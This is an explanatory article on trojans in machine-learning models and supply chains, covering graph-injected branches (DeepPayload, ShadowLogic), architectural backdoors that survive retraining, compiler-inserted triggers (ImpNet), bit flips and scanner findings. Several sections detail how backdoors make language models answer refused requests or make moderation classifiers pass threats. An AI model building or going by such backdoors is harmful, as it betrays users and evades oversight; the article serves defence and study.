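# Trojans in compiled machine-learning models and the risks of outsourced training and hosted models

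## How a trained model becomes running code, and where it can be altered

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone has put into a machine-learning model or the software around it, and that appears only under a set condition. A road-sign reader with a trojan might work normally for years and misread only stop signs that carry a particular sticker. In the earliest trojans, an attacker tampered with the training data so that the model learned the bad behaviour. After training, other programs save the model to a file, translate it into fast code for a particular chip, load it on a server and use it to answer requests. Whoever controls one of those programs can change what the model does without altering the version its developers tested. Many organisations also pay someone else to train a model, or use one that runs on another company's machines, and then they cannot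 see most of these steps.

### From training to a saved file

A city might buy a small image classifier to sort photographs of road signs into ten kinds. Each photograph is 32 pixels by 32 with three colour values per pixel, which gives the model 3,072 input numbers. The model outputs a score for each kind of sign, and the kind with the highest score is its answer. It computes the scores through a series of simple operations. Convolutions slide small grids of numbers over the image to pick out edges and shapes, normalisation rescales the results, activation functions turn negative values into zero, and a last layer produces the ten scores. If that layer receives 64 numbers, it has 640 weights (64 × 10) and ten added constants. Training adjusts all such values throughout the model until the scores fit photographs that people have already labelled.

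The finished model has two parts: the weights, which are the learned numbers, and the computation graph, which is the list of operations and how they connect. In PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, the graph at first exists only as ordinary Python code, and the framework runs each operation as it reaches it, which is called eager execution. *Flashlight* (2025), a paper on extending PyTorch's compiler, describes this design as flexible and intuitive but notes that it hinders optimisations that need a fixed graph.

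Next, someone saves the model to a file. Some file formats, such as safetensors, hold only weights, while ONNX also holds the graph. A few older formats can also carry program code that runs when a user opens the file. According to *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, which is a project of the standards body OASIS, different teams typically handle each stage, and the model sits in separate storage between stages. In the paper's example, an insider could exploit badly set storage permissions or weak signing to alter the weights, and every application built on them would inherit the change.

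### What a compiler does to the graph

A deep-learning compiler turns the computation graph into fast code for particular hardware. It first builds its own version of the graph, in which each node is an operation and each edge is a block of numbers passed between operations. PyTorch's current compiler gets this graph through TorchDynamo, a component that extracts the operations from the running Python program and passes them to a second component, TorchInductor (*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, 2026).

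Then the compiler simplifies. It computes in advance anything that does not depend on the input, deletes operations whose results go nowhere, and merges neighbouring operations into one, which engineers call fusion. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a miniature case. A model of two operators computes

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

and the compiler replaces the whole expression with 0.1x + 0.2. For x = 2 both give 0.4. The merged version saves work because the chip no longer has to store an intermediate result and fetch it again.

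The compiler then lowers the model, which means rewriting each operation in terms closer to the hardware, with explicit loops, memory layout and division of work between processor cores. It may also quantise the model at this stage, storing numbers with fewer bits. Finally, it produces machine code. TorchInductor uses conventional compilers (GCC or Clang) for this last step on ordinary processors, and Triton on graphics processors. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, note that each operation, or each fused group, typically becomes one function in the machine code. The compiled road-sign classifier would be perhaps a dozen such functions plus the weights.

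How much compiling helps depends heavily on the model. Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026), in *Deep Learning Compilers*, timed five small graphs with and without TorchInductor on one graphics card. A chain of simple operations on single numbers ran 8.21 times faster with it and needed 32 MB of extra memory instead of 192 MB. An attention block, the core component of language models, ran no faster. The graph most like the road-sign classifier, a block of convolutions and normalisation, ran 1.12 times faster, and it would take about 28,600 calls to save as much time as compiling took. A busy service handles that many calls quickly, so people still compile.

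Compiling shifts the model's outputs slightly, because computers round after every arithmetic step and doing the steps in another order can change the last digits. Wen and colleagues found differences of up to 0.000055 on the convolution block. Chen and colleagues ran 100 test images through each of three models, before and after compiling, with three compilers and on two kinds of hardware. Compiling always changed the scores a little but never changed the chosen labels.

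Chen and colleagues are careful to call that second result observable decision equivalence, meaning that the original and the compiled model choose the same label on every input in a finite sample. This is weaker than equivalence on all inputs. With 256 possible levels for each of 3,072 values, the number of possible road-sign images has about 7,400 digits, so nobody can test them all. A compiled model that misbehaves only on some rare pattern will pass the usual check.

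### Running the model and answering requests

There are two common ways to run the result. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), a paper on trojans that a compiler inserts, describes how both work in the compiler TVM. In graph mode, TVM writes the top-level graph as structured text and compiles only the functions that the graph calls. A separate program, the runtime, reads the graph and calls the functions in order. In ahead-of-time mode, TVM compiles the entire model into a single library of machine code.

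The choice affects how easily an auditor can inspect the model. An auditor can read the text graph and notice an operation that doesn't belong, but would first have to reconstruct the graph from the ahead-of-time library. Liu and colleagues showed that this reconstruction is feasible for standard compilers and ordinary PC processors, but left deliberately obfuscated code for later work.

The last stage is serving the model. The city's application sends a photograph over the network, and a server checks who is asking, decodes and resizes the image, runs the model, may filter the answer, and returns "stop sign". The user sees this as one exchange. The Coalition for Secure AI treats each filter as a component that has its own dependencies and could itself be compromised. It warns that someone who controlled the filters could bypass them for chosen users or queries while monitoring showed nothing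 unusual. Such an attack would not require altering the model.

### Trojan, trigger and payload

The trigger is the condition that activates a trojan. It is usually something in the input, but it can also be the way the model is executed, since some trojans stay inert until somebody compiles or quantises the model. The payload is what the attacker has added to act once the trigger occurs, such as a set of altered weights or a few extra functions in the machine code.

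*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) shows how varied input triggers can be. TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and its evaluators built thousands of models with trojans for others to find. The early models classified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, with a coloured polygon as the trigger. Some polygons worked on any sign, while others worked only on one kind of sign, only in one position, or only in red. To restrict a polygon to one kind of sign, the evaluators also put it on other signs during training and left those labels correct. One family of triggers tinted the whole picture, for example in sepia, so a search for small suspicious shapes would miss them.

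A model can behave as if it contains a trojan when it doesn't. A badly trained model may consistently misread one kind of sign, and an attacker can sometimes compute a disturbance (an adversarial example) that fools a model nobody has tampered with. Someone has to put a trojan in a model, but the model's behaviour alone may not reveal that this happened. Reese and colleagues report that false positives, often plain misclassification errors, were a major problem throughout the programme.

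Researchers usually measure a trojan with two numbers, clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If the clean road-sign classifier labels 950 of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly and the copy with the trojan labels 947 correctly, clean accuracy has dropped from 95.0% to 94.7%. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the copy labels as the attacker wants. If the copy labels 980 of 1,000 photographs of stop signs with the sticker as "speed limit", the rate is 98%. Running the same 1,000 photographs through the clean classifier shows how much of that rate the sticker causes without the trojan. If the clean classifier labels 5 of them "speed limit", the sticker on its own accounts for half a percentage point.

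Clifford and colleagues prefer to report the drop in clean accuracy rather than the accuracy itself, because the drop does not depend on how good the clean model was. They also advise caution when comparing papers, since papers use different models, data and triggers.

But the city cannot calculate either number. It has no clean copy to compare with, and on 1,000 photographs chance alone moves a score of 95% by about 0.7 points in either direction, so 94.7% looks ordinary. It would also need to know the trigger to measure the attack success rate.

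### Four meanings of "binary-level"

Writers use "binary-level" for attacks that have little in common beyond happening below the level of readable model code.

A trojan can consist of operations added to a model's compiled code. *DeepPayload* (2021) reverse-engineered compiled models of the kind found in phone apps and injected a small trigger detector with a conditional branch, so that each model gives its normal answer unless the detector fires. The learned weights can stay unchanged. The trojan in *ImpNet* has a similar structure, but the compiler adds it.

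Another attack alters the bits that store the model's weights. In the common 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and 23 hold the fraction. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of a weight of 0.5 gives about 0.50000006, a change nobody would notice, while flipping its highest exponent bit gives roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Useful changes lie between those extremes, and finding them takes some calculation but not much data. Reese and colleagues describe one method that edited trojans into language models of 1.5 and 6 billion weights using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, often with success rates near 100%.

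The phrase can also mean ordinary malware that travels inside a model file and targets the computer. The model's predictions then hardly matter except as cover. In *MalModel* (2024), researchers hid 2.09 MB of malware in the weights of a 4.73 MB phone model and lost only 0.4% in accuracy. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, issued jointly by cyber-security agencies of eight countries in March 2026, distinguishes three risks that people easily confuse: models with a hidden trigger, malicious code that runs when a user loads a model, and malware hidden in the weights. In *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish traditional trojan programs, which mainly steal private information, from neural-network trojans, which make the model give the answer that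 the attacker wants.

Finally, an attacker can change bits in memory while the model runs. The usual technique, Rowhammer, accesses rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The file on disk stays intact, so its checksum still matches. Earlier research mostly studied attacks on the weights and ways to protect them. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) argues that this focus underestimates the danger for compiled models, because a standalone executable makes the model's structure easier to attack as well. The paper reports tests on 16 such executables and working attacks on real memory modules.

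### Who controls each point

Clifford and colleagues mapped the whole pipeline and identified 24 places where an attacker could insert a trojan and 24 where a defender could look for one. Fourteen of the insertion points come after training, so a developer who tests the model as soon as training ends will miss any trojan inserted at those points. The table below groups their points by who controls them and adds the serving interface, which their map omits. A kernel, in the fifth row, is a routine that carries out one operation on the chip.

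| Point of attack | Who controls it | What the customer can still inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and training run | Model supplier | Finished weights and the model's answers; the data only if the supplier shares them |
| Computation graph | Model supplier | The network definition, side by side with the published design it follows |
| Saved model file | Model supplier, then whoever runs the storage or download site | File format, checksum, signature |
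| Compiler | Compiler author | Source code, if it is open; the compiled model's answers next to the original's |
| Compiler extensions, libraries, ready-made kernels | Package maintainer | Version and checksum; source code for some, machine code alone for others |
| Compiled model | Whoever ran the compiler, often the supplier or an app developer | Machine code, with a decompiler and much labour |
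| Runtime and operating system | The customer on its own machines, otherwise the cloud host | Everything on its own machines; elsewhere, what the host reports or vouches for with a signed statement |
| Weights and code in memory | Whoever runs the machine, unless an attacker on it can flip bits | Memory compared with the file, on the customer's own machines |
| Processor, firmware, drivers | Chip maker | Signatures on firmware and drivers; next to nothing of the circuits |
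| Serving interface | Cloud host | Requests and replies |

Reese and colleagues regard trojans in the graph (the second row) as the easier kind to discover. Most models follow well-known published designs, so a buyer can check the network definition on receipt and ask about any deviation. TrojAI left such trojans aside for that reason. But this check is possible only if the buyer receives a network definition. A city that gets the road-sign classifier as an ahead-of-time library has none to check, so extra operations in the graph are about as well hidden as altered weights.

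NCSC New Zealand points out that checksums, in the third row, verify a file against its source but don't cover changes made before publication. If the checksum matches, the city has the file the supplier published, including anything the supplier's own tools had already added to it.

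## Adding a hidden branch to a finished model

To put a trojan in the road-sign classifier, an attacker needs only a copy of the packaged model and a way to replace the original file with an altered one. The attacker doesn't have to be the supplier or know anything about how the model was trained. The attack leaves every learned weight unchanged and adds a second path through the computation graph, from the photograph to the scores, which determines the scores when the trigger is in view.

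### Opening the file and adding a path

*DeepPayload* studies models inside phone apps, built with TensorFlow or its mobile version, TensorFlow Lite. The paper calls these models compiled, but the files hold a packaged graph rather than machine code, so recovering the graph mainly requires decoding a known file format. A program then counts each node's connections to find the input node, which has no incoming connections, and the output node, which has no outgoing ones.

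The researchers insert four parts between these ends: an operation that resizes the image, a small neural network (the trigger detector) that estimates the probability that the image contains the trigger, a constant that holds the attacker's chosen answer, and a selector. They give the selector's result the name of the old output, because some software looks up results by name, and save the graph in its original format. The app can then load the new file without any change to its code.

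### Choosing between two answers with arithmetic

An ordinary program would handle the selection with an "if" statement. The operations in these models are numerical and run on every input, so the altered model computes both answers each time and combines them:

output = (1 − d) × normal output + d × attacker's output

Here d is 1 if the detector finds the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a two-class version of the road-sign classifier gives a photograph 0.92 for "stop sign" and 0.08 for "speed limit", and the attacker has stored 0.01 and 0.99.

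| | "stop sign" | "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 1 × 0.92 + 0 × 0.01 = 0.92 | 1 × 0.08 + 0 × 0.99 = 0.08 |
| d = 1 | 0 × 0.92 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 0 × 0.08 + 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 |

The selector first has to turn the detector's probability into exactly 0 or 1. If a harmless red object gave a probability of 0.3 and the model used that number directly, the scores would become 0.647 and 0.353. The label would still be right, but the drop in confidence might attract attention. A hard cut-off leaves the normal scores unchanged. It would interfere with training, because training uses the slope of the error to adjust each weight and a jump from 0 to 1 has no usable slope, but this doesn't matter when the model is already trained.

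The attacker's output can be any list of numbers of the right length. For example, a face-login app turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list for the phone's owner. An attacker who has a photograph of the owner can compute that list and store it as the constant output, so anyone who holds up the trigger passes as the owner.

### How often the trigger worked

The DeepPayload detector has only 30,625 weights. The researchers assumed that the attacker had five photographs of the trigger and a public image collection to train it with. They pasted the trigger into 13,394 images at varying sizes, angles and brightness, and kept the same images without it. They also pasted unrelated pictures into a third set and labelled it as negative, so the detector couldn't succeed just by detecting pasted images. For each visual feature, the detector keeps the strongest response from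 anywhere in the picture, so a small trigger in a corner counts as much as one in the middle.

For the test, 30 people each took four indoor photographs, four outdoor photographs and four portraits. In each group of four, one photograph had no trigger and the other three showed an alert icon on a phone screen, a handwritten "T" or a face mask.

The 93.5% success rate in the paper's abstract is the detector's accuracy for the alert icon, which counts correct decisions on photographs both with and without the icon. The attack success rate was 89.3% for the icon, 73.2% for the mask and 58.1% for the handwritten letter. These rates are still useful to an attacker, who can hold the object closer or at a better angle. MobileNetV2, a standard network with about 74 times as many weights as the detector, did worse when the researchers trained it on the same pictures, with rates of 69.0%, 46.3% and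 38.4%, respectively.

They then added the icon branch to five well-known image classifiers. The branch increased processing time by 0.2 to 1.3 milliseconds per image, in models that originally took 29 to 192 milliseconds. Accuracy on 2,000 ordinary images fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

The original weights were intact, so false alarms caused all of that loss, and its size implies that the detector fired on roughly 1.3% to 2% of ordinary images. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would probably miss this. But every false alarm produces the same label, which would stand out to anyone who sorted the errors by label. These classifiers distinguish 1,000 kinds of object, so a random 2,000 images would include about two of any one kind, while the false alarms would add about 26 to 40 answers with that one label.

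### The study of Google Play apps

To see how many real apps were open to the attack, the researchers collected 43,507 Android apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a TensorFlow model. An automatic process unpacked each of these, added the branch to its model and rebuilt the app. Fifty-four of them (46.6%) still ran normally, which the researchers counted as success. This figure therefore measures how many apps run with an altered model, not how often the trigger worked in them. Twenty-one of the 54 had more than 100,000 downloads, and one was a payment app with more than 100 million.

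The researchers then demonstrated wrong answers in three apps. A traffic-sign app identified a stop sign with a sticker as "no stopping", a face-login app mistook one person for another, and an app that reads out banknotes for blind people identified a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. The researchers also submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and it reported nothing. Antivirus programs mostly look for known features of malicious code, and the attack had not changed any code.

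Of the 62 failures, 34 involved apps with some protection against repackaging, such as a check of the developer's signature when the app starts. The other 28 came from limits of the tool: it couldn't decode 18 models, eight others didn't take colour images, and two used incompatible number formats. The researchers expected that an attacker could fix most of these with more engineering.

All of this happened on copies in a laboratory. A real attacker would still have to persuade people to install the rebuilt app, or intercept a model that an app downloads separately.

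### Adding single neurons

The extra path can be much smaller than this. *PoTrojan* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2018) adds single neurons between the existing layers of a network. Its smallest example reads four binary digits and outputs the corresponding number from 0 to 15. The extra neuron adds up the digits, produces 1 only if the sum is 4, and connects to the final output with a weight of −1. On the input 1111, the model's output drops from 14.922 to 13.922, which rounds to 14 instead of the correct 15. The other 15 outputs stay the same to the last printed digit. In a second example, the network picks one of 16 labels, and the extra neuron has a very large weight towards label 0, so the network labels 1111 as 0. In both examples, the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives.

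For a real image classifier, the attacker runs one chosen picture through the model, records the weighted sum that reaches the new neuron, and sets the neuron to fire only on that sum. Other pictures will almost never produce the same sum. But compiling changes the rounding slightly, so a neuron that needs an exact match might never fire in the compiled model. A detector that recognises a kind of object is more tolerant of these small changes.

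TrojanNet (2020) is harder to classify because two research groups used that name in the same year for different designs. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes it in one passage as a whole classifier hidden in a host network and triggered by a tiny pattern of pixels. If that classifier is a separate addition, the original weights can stay as they are, and the attacker can choose its labels. In another passage, the survey describes a secret key that rearranges the host's own weights into a second model. The attacker can choose what the second model does, but the same weights have to be trained to serve both models, so this version doesn't suit a model that is already finished.

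### Branches that survive retraining

A buyer who distrusts a model's weights may discard them and retrain the same network on clean data. DeepPayload's trigger detector is itself a trained network, so this would erase it if the buyer also resets the detector's weights. An architectural trojan (called an "architectural backdoor" in the literature) instead builds the detector from fixed operations with no learned weights. Retraining changes the weights but not the graph, so the detector remains.

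Childress and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights of a model with a hidden branch and retrained it on clean images. The trojan still worked on 96.2% of triggered images, compared with less than 2% for a conventional trojan stored only in the weights. In another study, which used a checkerboard trigger, removing the branch reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 2% without lowering accuracy on clean images.

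After retraining, the attacker's control over the output depends on where the branch rejoins the network. If it overwrites the final scores, the attacker can still pick the label, as long as the labels stay in the same order. If it rejoins halfway, the later layers have new weights that the attacker has never seen. A strong enough signal can still disrupt the answer, but steering the answer towards one label is much harder. The survey notes that most published work aims at a particular wrong answer and that simple disruption deserves attention too.

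Because the trojan is part of the network's design, an attacker can also add it before the model is finished. Some companies use software to search for good network designs, and an attacker who alters how it scores them can make it favour those with a dormant shortcut. In a user study that Childress and colleagues cite, reviewers spotted an injected branch only 37% of the time. A compromised compiler can add the same sort of branch later, as in ImpNet. If the branch carries data between inputs, it can leak one user's data to another when a server processes their requests together.

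### ShadowLogic and ONNX graphs

The ONNX format is a convenient target because the file stores the entire graph and many runtimes can read it. In 2024 HiddenLayer, an AI security company, published a technique for ONNX models that it calls ShadowLogic. Its researchers took ResNet, a common image classifier, and added a branch of a few operations that checks for pure red pixels. If it finds any, it adds a large value to the score for "tench", a kind of fish. In a test on 11 pictures, the model gave all the originals their normal labels and labeled every copy with a red square as tench. This shows that the method works, but 11 pictures are too few to measure how often it would fail or trigger by accident.

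The trigger can also be the model's own answer. In a second version, the branch changed every "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian" with no mark in the photograph. HiddenLayer also altered YOLO, a model that finds objects in video, to stop reporting a person when a person and a cup appeared in the same scene. The YOLO branch used a real "if" operation, so the arithmetic trick isn't always needed.

In a language model, the branch also needs a way to carry the result of its trigger check to later steps, because the model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and the prompt passes through the graph only at the first step. When HiddenLayer's researchers altered Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, their branch compared the prompt with a trigger phrase and left a marker in the cache, the store of intermediate values carried from step to step. At each later step, the branch read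 the marker and output the next token of a sentence the researchers had written in advance.

*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) uses the technique to make Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse, with a success rate above 60%. In this attack, the attacker controls whether the model complies, but the model generates the response. The method requires small changes to the model's parameters, so it does more than add a branch.

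The evidence that ShadowLogic survives further training is weaker than for the architectural trojans above. HiddenLayer stated in 2024 that the branch persists through fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task) but reported no fine-tuning experiment. In an August 2025 follow-up, which used a classifier for a camera, HiddenLayer wrote that a compromised model stays compromised through conversions and modifications. Childress and colleagues write that ShadowLogic survives full retraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, but the 2024 publication describes no such test. The branch could plausibly survive fine-tuning when the added operations are fixed, since fine-tuning normally does not change the graph.

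### Do the PAIT entries confirm cases in the wild?

In their survey, Childress and colleagues write that Protect AI, a company that scans models for threats, has provided the "first confirmed examples" of hidden branches in models shared on public hubs. They cite two entries in its threat database, PAIT-ONNX-200 and PAIT-TF-200, which they say document models that gained their branches during export to ONNX or TensorFlow's SavedModel format.

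The entries are help pages for people whose model has failed a scan, and they only define a category of detection. The ONNX entry, now in Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, explains that the code marks an ONNX file with an architectural backdoor, typically a parallel path from input to output. It illustrates the harm with an imaginary bank whose model reads cheques, and recommends viewing the graph in a program such as Netron. The company's TensorFlow entry follows the same pattern. Neither entry names an affected model or gives a date, a trigger or an account of an attack. The survey lists its source as a report of backdoors "Found in the Wild", but the address leads to Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats*, which has the same general text. JFrog, another security company, has a similar category in *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs*.

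Elsewhere in the survey, Childress and colleagues are more cautious. They write that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the flagged branches, so they treat the branches as suspicious rather than as confirmed exploits. The entries support this second reading.

The survey also cites totals from Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), a progress report on scanning Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. By April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These totals cover every kind of threat, including files that can run code when a user loads them, and the company gives no separate count for architectural trojans. The report says the company "identified additional architectural backdoors", but the explanation that follows is about extending the scanner to more file formats.

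Scan results for individual models add little information. Palo Alto Networks' *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget*, a scan result from October 2024, lists the code PAIT-ONNX-200 and the verdict "Suspicious" but includes no trigger or analysis. The category was still in use in July 2026, when Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* gave the same verdict on a model in Nvidia's account.

At least one developer has disputed such a finding. In *security warning on model.onnx*, a user called hugging-joe asked about a warning on a text model. Its developer, Minish Lab, replied that they believed it was a false positive and suggested that the model's unusual structure had triggered the scanner. Their reply doesn't prove this, but they pointed to their published conversion code, which anyone can check.

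This kind of scan is likely to raise false alarms, because harmless models also contain parallel paths. Many image classifiers have skip connections, which carry data past several layers. The gated recurrent unit, an old and common component of models for text and sound, combines its previous state with new values using the formula (1 − z) × new + z × old, which has the same form as DeepPayload's selector. A structural scanner would need to determine what sets z or d to tell a trojan from ordinary design.

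The survey's example, SoccerTwos.onnx, has the same problem. The *Deep RL Course documentation* describes SoccerTwos as a game in which learners on a Hugging Face course pit their models against each other, so many people have uploaded files with similar names. Suprabound's repository for the course, *poca-SoccerTwos-v1.0.0*, has seven ONNX files saved at different points in training. Hugging Face marks all seven "Suspicious" and the corresponding PyTorch files "Safe", but that page doesn't show which detection was responsible. Bodolaz's *Unit-7* has another flagged SoccerTwos file.

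A tampered export tool could produce this pattern, but so could a normal one whose graphs resemble what the scanner flags as a backdoor. The second explanation seems more likely for coursework by unrelated learners. Someone could confirm tampering by finding an input that makes one of these models malfunction and tracing the malfunction to the suspicious branch.

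## A compiler or runtime extension that inserts the trojan

A buyer can receive a clean model, check its graph against the published design, compile it on their own computers and still end up with a trojan. The compiler can add a hidden branch while it translates the graph, or a runtime extension can interfere while the model trains or runs.

### Thompson's argument about compilers

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained the problem for ordinary software in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described a modified C compiler that inserted a backdoor only when compiling the Unix login program. The compiled program accepted each user's real password and also one that Thompson knew. The login program's source code was unchanged, so reading it would not reveal the backdoor.

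Anyone who read the compiler's source would still have noticed the change. Thompson got around this because the C compiler is written in C, and people build each new version with the previous one. He gave a harmless example of how a compiler can keep something that its source no longer contains. To add support for the vertical tab symbol, a programmer writes the tab's character code, 11, into the compiler's source and builds a new compiler. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with the symbol itself, because the new compiler already translates the symbol to 11. After that, the number exists only in the compiler's machine code.

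Thompson's trojan persists in the same way. He added a second change that detects when the compiler is compiling its own source and inserts both changes into the new compiler. After installing that compiler, he could delete both changes from the source, and every later compiler built from the clean source would still contain them. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He added that the same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or a chip's microcode, where it would be harder to find.

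Most of this carries over to neural networks. A clean computation graph doesn't prove that the compiled model is clean, just as clean source code didn't prove that the login program was. Thompson's compiler had to detect one particular program, while a compiler that attacks models has to detect what kind of model it is compiling. According to *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post by the researchers behind ImpNet, the compiler needs to work out, for example, whether the model handles images or text, and add a trigger that suits the model.

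But ImpNet copies only the first half of Thompson's attack. It changes the compiler's source, so rebuilding the compiler from a clean copy would remove it. The second half of Thompson's attack could fix that weakness, but ImpNet does not implement it.

### How ImpNet reaches a user

ImpNet (Clifford et al., released in 2022 and formally published in 2024) assumes that the attacker controls the compiler, or at least the part that produces code for one kind of chip. The paper describes three ways this could happen.

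In the precompiled-model case, the user downloads a model that the attacker has already compiled. Apps usually ship their models at least partly compiled, so downloading compiled models is common. The researchers acknowledge that this attacker could just as easily use another kind of trojan, but they argue that ImpNet is harder to detect. In the binary-compiler case, the user doesn't audit the compiler's source code, and either installs the compiler as machine code or sends the model to a company that compiles and deploys it. In the last case, the attacker writes a useful addition to an uncompromised open-source compiler and hides in it the code that inserts the trojan. The addition could be a new optimisation pass or a backend that supports a new kind of chip. The attack depends on the project's reviewers missing the hidden code. They may accept ready-made machine code or check only that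 the addition gives correct results on normal inputs.

For the experiments, the researchers altered TVM's top-level Python build function so that it adds a trigger detector to the graph just before TVM lowers it. The detector's result then selects either the normal output or the attacker's, using the same kind of multiplication as DeepPayload. The researchers chose TVM's ahead-of-time mode to make the added branch harder to find. The change had a negligible effect on speed and resource use.

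These experiments are better evidence for the first two situations than for a contributed backend. A backend receives the model only after the compiler has lowered it, so the attacker would have to insert the trojan at that lower level. Clifford and colleagues consider this possible, but all their results come from insertion into the graph. They tried one lower-level design, in which a second thread writes to the same output as the model and finishes last only when the trigger is present. This trojan would be very hard to find by reading the code, but it didn't work because TVM turned the parallel loop into a serial one.

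### A trigger made of repetition

A compiler can insert any test that the graph's operations can express, so the trigger doesn't have to be something a network could learn. In ImpNet, the attacker chooses a string of ones and zeros, and the trigger is present if, somewhere in the input, a single value appears at every position marked 1 and at none marked 0. With the string 101001, the words "and rain and more snow and" would activate the trojan, because "and" is in the first, third and sixth places and nowhere else. Any other word repeated at those positions would work too.

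The text experiment used a model that flags harmful content. When the attacker adds the word "and" at intervals in a threatening message, the model classifies it as harmless. The attacker can also trigger the trojan without changing the wording, by inserting blank braille characters, which look like spaces in many typefaces. The tokeniser, which splits text into units for the model, replaces each word containing one of these characters with the same "unknown" token, and the repeated token acts as the trigger. A defender can spot these odd characters more easily than a few extra "and"s.

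In images, the repeated value is a colour. The attacker picks a 10-by-10-pixel patch with little contrast, then sets each red, green and blue value to the patch's average for that colour or to one step away from it. Each value has 256 levels, so people can't see the difference.

How hard it is to find the trigger by trial depends on the number of possible patterns. For text, Clifford and colleagues assume that the tester knows that the trigger uses seven "and"s with a spacing of at most nine, and that every spacing from one to nine is equally likely. Counting one spacing for each "and" gives

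9⁷ = 4,782,969 patterns, and log₂(4,782,969) ≈ 22.2 bits.

For images, each of the 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 colour values either equals the average or doesn't. That gives 2³⁰⁰ patterns (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), or 300 bits.

Suppose that a tester tries a million random text patterns, each in a message that the clean model would flag. If the compiler has inserted one trigger and the tester picks every pattern independently, the chance of hitting it at least once is

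1 − (1 − 1/4,782,969)¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.19, or about 19%.

For the image trigger, a million attempts have a chance of about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁵.

The text trigger is therefore weak against a determined tester who knows the style. At 100 messages a second, trying all 4.8 million patterns would take about 13 hours. The true count may be lower, because seven "and"s have only six spacings between them. If the text before the first "and" and after the last doesn't matter, there are 9⁶ = 531,441 patterns, and a million random attempts would succeed about 85% of the time. Clifford and colleagues say only that 22 bits will fend off a "casual defender". They also found no match in Wikipedia, but few writers put seven "and"s that close together, so the search mainly shows that the trojan is unlikely to activate by accident.

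An attacker could fix the problem with a longer pattern, since each extra spacing multiplies the number of possible patterns by nine. A real tester would also probably not know the style of trigger, because whoever writes a dishonest compiler can choose almost any condition to activate the trojan.

The image trigger depends on exact colour values, which a camera won't reproduce, so a sticker on a real stop sign would almost certainly fail. The attacker has to supply the image file and predict any processing that happens before the model receives it. Both are much easier with a website that accepts uploads than with a camera in a car.

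### Test results and the machine code

ImpNet worked on 100% of triggered inputs and did not reduce clean accuracy, for both images and text. Its detector tests for exact equality, so it makes no errors as long as the input arrives unchanged. Two earlier trojans in the paper's comparison also average 100% success with no loss of accuracy, although Clifford and colleagues say that no earlier trojan performed this well. ImpNet's main advantage is that the compiler inserts it after people have checked the training data, weights and graph.

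The researchers also used Ghidra, a reverse-engineering program, to search for the trojan in machine code. They examined BERT, an early language model, which they had compiled for ordinary PC processors. The trojan left the program's top-level structure unchanged, but it added about 600 lines (5%) to a function of 12,000 lines, along with calls to three additional functions. Their names refer to a sliding window and tests for equality, but an attacker who distributes the compiled model could remove the names. Ghidra already gave generic names to 114 functions in the same file, so three more would not stand out.

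Clifford and colleagues conclude from this that finding the trojan in a compiled model is intractable in general, but possible for someone who knows the precise attack. One inspection by the people who built the trojan is weak evidence for such a broad claim. A better test would give clean and altered models to independent auditors and count how many they sorted correctly. An auditor with a clean copy from a trusted build of the same compiler would probably find 600 extra lines quickly.

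The claim is more convincing when no such copy exists, because different compiler versions and settings also change the code. Even without one, an auditor could use Liu and colleagues' decompiler to look for an extra path from input to output, unless the attacker has obfuscated the code.

### Ways to block a dishonest compiler

Clifford and colleagues discuss several defences but do not test them. One is to add slight random noise to each image or compress it as a JPEG, which could disable the published version of the attack by changing the exact values that the trigger needs. An attacker could respond with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant information so that the pattern survives small changes, and a 300-bit trigger has plenty of room for one. Stronger noise would make the model less useful.

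A user could also run the model twice, once on the original input and once on a noisy copy, and treat completely different answers as a warning. This doubles the computation. The two runs must be fully separate, because a malicious compiler that combined them into one optimised program could add the trojan to that program. A trigger that survives noise would also defeat this check.

Compiling each layer separately would prevent the compiler from handling the model's input and its final answer together. But the first layer could reproduce the trigger in an unimportant part of its output, and each later layer could pass it on until the last one changed the answer. Using a different compiler for every layer would make this harder, but it would also give attackers more compilers to target, and a compromised first layer could do serious damage on its own.

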